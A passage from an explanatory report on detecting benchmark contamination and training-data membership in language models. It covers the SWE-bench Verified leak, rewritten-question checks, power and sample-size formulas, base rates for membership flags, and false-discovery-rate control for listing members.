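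Rewriting a question so that its answer changes may expose more memorisation. Wei and colleagues found that training the Hubble models on a leaked WinoGrande sentence did not help with its partner, which differs by a word and has a different answer. A model that has only memorised an answer should fail on such a partner. But such changes can also affect difficulty. One of the chat models in *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* scored 86.1% on GSM8K, 82.6% on GSM1k and 75.9% on GSM-Plus, which alters the numbers in GSM8K problems or adds irrelevant information. The extra information could make the problems harder even for a model that never saw the originals.

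### How OpenAI concluded that SWE-bench Verified had leaked

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks taken from real bug reports in public Python projects. A model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because every leading model it tested had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training.

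OpenAI tested what models could recall of each task and its official fix, rather than rewriting the tasks. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. Claude quoted a code comment from one fix word for word. Gemini, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the task description, along with the fix and its line numbers. OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible, because their hidden tests required details missing from the descriptions. On one of these tasks, GPT-5.2 mentioned the missing detail in its reasoning. It was a parameter that the model recalled from a later version of the software.

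This evidence depends on how much a model could have guessed from the prompt, which varies between examples. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix after a hint that the code should not query the database when the username is missing. A good programmer could guess most of that fix from the hint, but not its check for a missing password. GPT-5 could see the official fixes and might have revealed too much, so OpenAI used another model to check for this.

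OpenAI also prompted models about a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found fewer and milder cases, with no model reproducing a complete fix. The comparison is useful, but the newer tasks are longer, so complete fixes may be harder to reproduce even if the models had the same exposure to both benchmarks.

The leak is well established, but the evidence does not show where the models learned the fixes, since the projects' own public code also contains them. OpenAI does not estimate how many points the leak added. It also had other reasons for dropping the benchmark. It examined 138 tasks that one of its models often failed and judged that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, then withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

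Later work tried to measure how widespread the recall is. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tested models without showing them the projects' code and reports evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks for every model. On more than 18%, the models recalled details of the fix or the tests. The larger figure includes cases in which a model named only the right files or functions, which it may have guessed. Results from Liang and colleagues, cited in *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), suggest how often models can guess correctly. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench tasks and up to 53% of the time on tasks from outside the benchmark.

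Anthropic has used rewritten questions for some benchmarks, including CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, part of an outside summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company altered CharXiv questions or images by hand and tried to keep the difficulty the same. *Section 6* of the summary reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the altered versions, and that the other models tested also did slightly better on the altered ones. The summary concludes that memorisation had little effect. However, the altered questions may have been easier, and checking this would require results from a clean model or from unpublished control questions.

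For another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, Anthropic found many of the images in its training data from textbook and homework sites. It could not easily write equally difficult variants, so it left the benchmark's results out of the system card.

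## How large must an audit be, and what does a negative result mean?

Opoku and Banahene found no sign of a leak in five models, but their audit was so small that it would have missed a ten-point advantage at least nine times in ten. Dataset inference had enough data but wrongly flagged MMLU's train split because the comparison was biased. The study of 335 evaluations contains both kinds of failure. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, point out that researchers usually report the two together. They need to be reported separately because more data helps when a test is too small but makes a biased test worse.

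Suppose a developer trained on none of the suspect texts, but those texts score 0.05 standard deviations higher than the comparison texts because their wording is slightly simpler. A test at the 5% level, with the comparison average known exactly, will wrongly indicate training 13% of the time with 100 suspect texts, 47% of the time with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000. It is therefore worth calculating a sample size only after blind baselines and negative controls have shown no sign of such a gap.

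### The smallest fraction an audit can detect

A developer may have trained on only some of a benchmark's questions. Shihab and colleagues call this unknown fraction α. They describe the strength of a score by its efficacy:

e = |mean score of seen items − mean score of unseen items| / standard deviation among unseen items

If unseen items average 2.00 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and seen items average 2.06, then e is 0.3. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, that corresponds to an AUC of about 0.58.

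The smallest detectable fraction follows in three steps:

1. Only a fraction α of the items have the higher average, so the average over the whole benchmark shifts by αe standard deviations.
2. The average of m independent items has a standard error of 1/√m standard deviations, so the shift is αe√m standard errors.
3. A one-sided test at the 5% level flags results more than 1.645 standard errors above the unseen average. To pass that line 80% of the time, the expected shift has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher, or about 2.486 in total.

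Setting αe√m equal to 2.486 gives

smallest detectable α = 2.486 / (e√m)

With e = 0.3 and m = 1,000, the detectable fraction is 2.486 / (0.3 × 31.6), or about 26%. If the developer had trained on 100 of the 1,000 questions, the test would detect it only about 24% of the time. Halving the detectable fraction takes four times as many items, but a benchmark has a limited number of questions.

| Efficacy | 100 items | 500 items | 1,000 items | 5,000 items |
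|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | none | none | 79% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 44% | 31% | 14% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% | 16% | 7% |
| 1.00 | 25% | 11% | 8% | 3.5% |

"None" means that the test would lack 80% power even if the developer had used every item.

These figures assume that the auditor knows the average score of unseen items exactly. An auditor who estimates it from n unseen items has to replace m with 1/(1/m + 1/n). With 250 unseen items, the 1,000 questions are only as informative as 200 would be if the average were known, and the smallest detectable fraction rises from 26% to 59%. No number of additional suspect questions would bring it below 52%. Rewordings of one question, or repeated answers to it, count as a single item.

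A better score helps only up to a limit. Let ρ be the highest efficacy that any score computed from the same model outputs could have. Shihab and colleagues prove that if αρ√m is 0.5, no test with a 5% false positive rate can have power above about 32%. If training leaves no trace in those outputs, ρ is zero and no sample is large enough to detect it.

### Does the formula predict real power?

Shihab and colleagues measured efficacy on one half of a set of labelled texts, then predicted how often a test would detect various fractions of seen texts in samples from the other half. Across six combinations of model and text source, the predictions explained 83% to 98% of the variation in actual power. However, the seen and unseen texts came from different collections, which a blind classifier separated with an AUC of about 0.95. The result therefore supports the arithmetic of how a gap between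 seen and unseen texts accumulates over many items, but doesn't establish that training caused the gap.

The formula did worse when used to choose a sample size. In 12 further experiments, 1,400 texts from one source were split at random, and a small model was trained on four copies of each text in one half. Nine experiments passed their validity checks. For detecting a seen fraction of 20% with 80% power, the formula gave sample sizes of 14 to 72 texts. Actual power at those sizes was 61% to 74% in eight experiments and 1% in the ninth, where the chosen score stopped working on new texts.

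They suspect that the normal approximation breaks down in such small samples and that their permutation test was slightly too strict, but they did not separate the two causes. The formula gave such small sample sizes because the scores in these nine experiments were very strong, with efficacies of about 1.7 to 3.5. The approximation should be better for a weak score and a large sample. In another experiment, with efficacies of 0.65 to 0.86, the formula gave sample sizes of 208 to 371 items, and the test reached 80% power at 256 or 512. These results are consistent with the formula but do not confirm it closely, because each tested size was double the previous one.

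Their repair is to simulate the audit:

1. Take the scores of texts known to be seen or unseen, and set half of the texts aside.
2. From the rest, draw a mock audit of m texts, 20% of them seen, and run exactly the test that the real audit will use.
3. Repeat this many times and count the detections. Increase m until the detection rate reaches 80%, with an allowance for uncertainty in the scores.
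4. Check that size on the texts set aside, and raise it by half or double it if the power falls short.

In eight of the nine experiments, this method gave sample sizes between 30 and 120 texts, and actual power was 79% to 92%. In the ninth, it found no adequate size. The formula gave a size of 22 texts for that experiment, which would have left the auditor with almost no chance of a detection.

### What a negative result rules out

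Efficacy depends on the form in which the questions appear in the training data. Shihab and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter Pythia model on questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in four forms. They measured the gap between the scores of exposed and held-out questions, then subtracted the corresponding gap in a copy trained without the questions.

| What the model trained on | Gap, in standard deviations |
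|---|---|
| Exact question and answer | 1.01 |
| Paraphrased question | 0.70 |
| Question with its words shuffled | 0.44 |
| Answer only | −0.01 |

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so an audit would need about twice as many items to detect paraphrases as exact copies, and about five times as many to detect shuffled versions. This score gives no usable sample size for answers alone. The ratios are rough because the model was small and the paraphrase group had fewer questions. Still, an auditor who measures efficacy on exact copies can't use that measurement to rule out training on paraphrases.

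After the test, a confidence limit is more informative than the planned power. Suppose the 1,000 questions score 0.01 standard deviations above the unseen average. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the shift is 0.01 + 1.645/√1000, or 0.062. Dividing by an efficacy of 0.3 gives an upper limit of 21% on the fraction seen. The auditor can say that the developer probably did not train on more than about a fifth of the questions in their exact wording. This finding is useful, but much weaker than showing that the benchmark is clean.

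Efficacy is hard to measure on a closed model because doing so requires items known to be in the training data, so the auditor can only report the limit for several plausible values of e. If e is 0.1 rather than 0.3, the same result allows a fraction of up to 62%.

Shihab and colleagues also derive a lower limit on α without assuming anything about the shape of the score distributions. The limit is valid but has little practical use, because it was zero in every audit of 512 items, even when some items had been in training. Certifying a fraction of 10% to 20% would have taken roughly 3,500 to 79,000 items in each group.

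### Why most flagged documents can be innocent

The chance that a flag on a single document is right depends on how common members are among the documents tested. In the OLMo 2 experiment, Banaei and colleagues caught 3.8% of members at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose an auditor applies that test to 100,000 documents, of which 0.2% are members:

- 200 members × 3.8% = about 8 correct flags
- 99,800 non-members × 1% = 998 false flags

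Under 1% of the flags are right. In general, for a share π of members,

share of flags that are right = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With the same test, the figure is 17% if 5% of the documents are members and 79% if half are. Even for papers repeated eight times in training, only 13% of the flags would be right with 0.2% members.

*Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) criticises earlier work for measuring precision on balanced sets of members and non-members, then drawing conclusions about settings where members are rare. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) had urged researchers to report detection at false positive rates of 0.1% or even 0.001%. But a stricter threshold does not always make a flag stronger evidence. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Banaei and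 colleagues' plain comparison caught only 0.19% of members, so a flag was weaker evidence than at 1%. Dividing each document's gain by its estimated noise raised detection to 2.94%, but if only 0.2% of documents were members, about 94% of the flags would still be wrong.

These calculations also assume that the stated false positive rate is accurate. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) attributes most of the lost precision in its experiments to the combination of rare members and a miscalibrated false positive rate. If members are rare and the true rate is 8% instead of 1%, the share of flags that are correct falls to roughly an eighth of what it would have been.

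In a dispute over one book, π has no standard value. It depends on the other evidence, such as whether the developer is known to have downloaded a library containing the book. An auditor can avoid guessing π by reporting the ratio TPR/FPR, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of membership. Here the ratio is 3.8, which would raise a 50% probability of membership to 79%.

When the test does not flag a document, the odds that the model was trained on it are multiplied by (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), which is 0.962/0.99, or 0.97. This lowers a 50% probability only to 49%, so the negative result is almost no evidence that the document was absent from training. For a collection-level test with 80% power and a 5% false positive rate, the factor is 0.2/0.95, or 0.21, which lowers a 50% probability to 17%. The collection-level figure applies only to exposure large enough for the test to have 80%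 power.

### Listing the members of a large collection

A publisher may want a list of the articles that a developer used, with only a small share of errors. Limiting the test's false positive rate does not ensure this. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* gives an example with a million candidates, of which 1,000 are members of the training set. A test with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.1% would list 800 members and 999 non-members, so 55.5% of the list would be wrong.

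They control that share instead, which statisticians call the false discovery rate. The method starts from the p-values described earlier, known as conformal p-values, which rank each candidate's score among those of n known non-members and so cannot be below 1/(n + 1). It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method from 1995. The auditor sorts the p-values of all N candidates from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which

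k-th lowest p-value ≤ (k/N) × limit

and lists the first k candidates.

Suppose there are ten candidates and the limit is 10%. The four lowest p-values are 0.004, 0.011, 0.025 and 0.06, and the rest are above 0.3. The third is below its threshold of 0.03 but the fourth is above its threshold of 0.04, so the list has three texts. If all ten texts were unused, about 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 of them would have a p-value of 0.025 or lower by chance, which is about 8% of the three listed.

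That calculation is conservative because it treats every candidate as unused. Liu and colleagues therefore multiply the p-values by their estimate of the share of candidates that are unused. If that estimate is 60%, the fourth p-value becomes 0.036 and they add that text to the list.

The method can also return an empty list. With 999 known non-members, no p-value can be below 0.001. In the example with a million candidates and a 10% limit, at least 10,000 candidates would have to reach that value before any could go on the list, and only about 1,800 would. When the list is empty, there may still be members among the candidates, but the auditor can't name them reliably.

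Liu and colleagues prove that, as the number of candidates grows, the average share of errors stays within the limit. This average is taken over many audits, so a particular list may contain more errors. The p-values depend on one another because they all use the same comparison set. Liu and colleagues rely on an earlier proof that the procedure remains valid under this kind of dependence. In *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues adjust the p-values for it in their method for image classifiers.

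Both methods need the known non-members to be exchangeable with the unused candidates. Liu and colleagues' experiments met this condition by splitting each dataset at random. On WikiMIA, with a limit of 5%, an average of 4.94% of the listed texts were listed wrongly, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method. These experiments confirm the mathematics, but they don't test the methods with a poorly matched comparison set.

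Suppose an auditor uses newer Wikipedia articles as the known non-members and screens 1,000 older articles, none of which the developer used. At the highest error rate that Duan and colleagues measured for a 1% threshold, about 103 articles will have p-values of 0.01 or less. With a limit of 10%, the procedure's threshold for the 103rd smallest p-value is 0.0103, so it wrongly lists at least 103 articles as training data.

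With well-matched non-members, the procedure produces short lists. Banaei and colleagues applied it with a 5% limit, using their nearly perfect reference model. The plain comparison flagged no members, even when half the candidates were members. After they divided each gain by its estimated noise, it flagged an average of 54 members out of 4,832, along with three non-members. Screening each source separately raised the average to 1,265 members, with 36 non-members, but flagged only five members when 5% of the candidates were members.

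### What to fix before testing and what to report

An auditor who chooses the score or comparison set after seeing the results can produce a positive finding from noise. A carelessly chosen sample size can also lead to a negative finding. The table lists the decisions to record before the audit and the information readers need afterwards.

| | Fix before the test | Report after it |
|---|---|---|
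| Claim | The model version, the texts, and whether near-copies or paraphrases count | The result for that claim, with any new claim labelled as exploratory |
| Sampling unit | Whole books, posts or questions, with variants grouped together | The number of independent units |
| Comparison set | Its source and the rules for selecting and matching texts | The blind classifier's AUC, with its uncertainty, and the texts left out |
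| Score | The formula, settings and any reference model | The result for this score, even if another did better |
| Threshold | The significance level or error limit, adjusted for the number of tests | The p-value or list, the size of the effect and its confidence interval |
| Controls | Which negative controls to run, and what counts as no effect | Every control result, including failures |
| Smallest detectable effect | The target power and assumed efficacy, preferably checked by simulation | The detectable fraction for each plausible efficacy and kind of exposure |
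| Tests run | All planned models, datasets and analyses | Every test, including abandoned and unplanned ones |

Rules set in advance matter most when they go against the researcher. Shihab and colleagues had decided to withdraw a claim about how well efficacy carried over to new texts if the typical error in sample size exceeded a factor of two. The error was a factor of 2.23 in their first experiment, so they withdrew the claim. They call their rules "predeclared" rather than "pre-registered" because they fixed them in their own scripts without filing a dated public record, so outsiders have to take their word for the order of events.

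The plan should also specify what the auditor will do if a validity check fails. For example, if a blind classifier separates the suspect set from the comparison set, the auditor should report the audit as inconclusive, even if the p-value is high.
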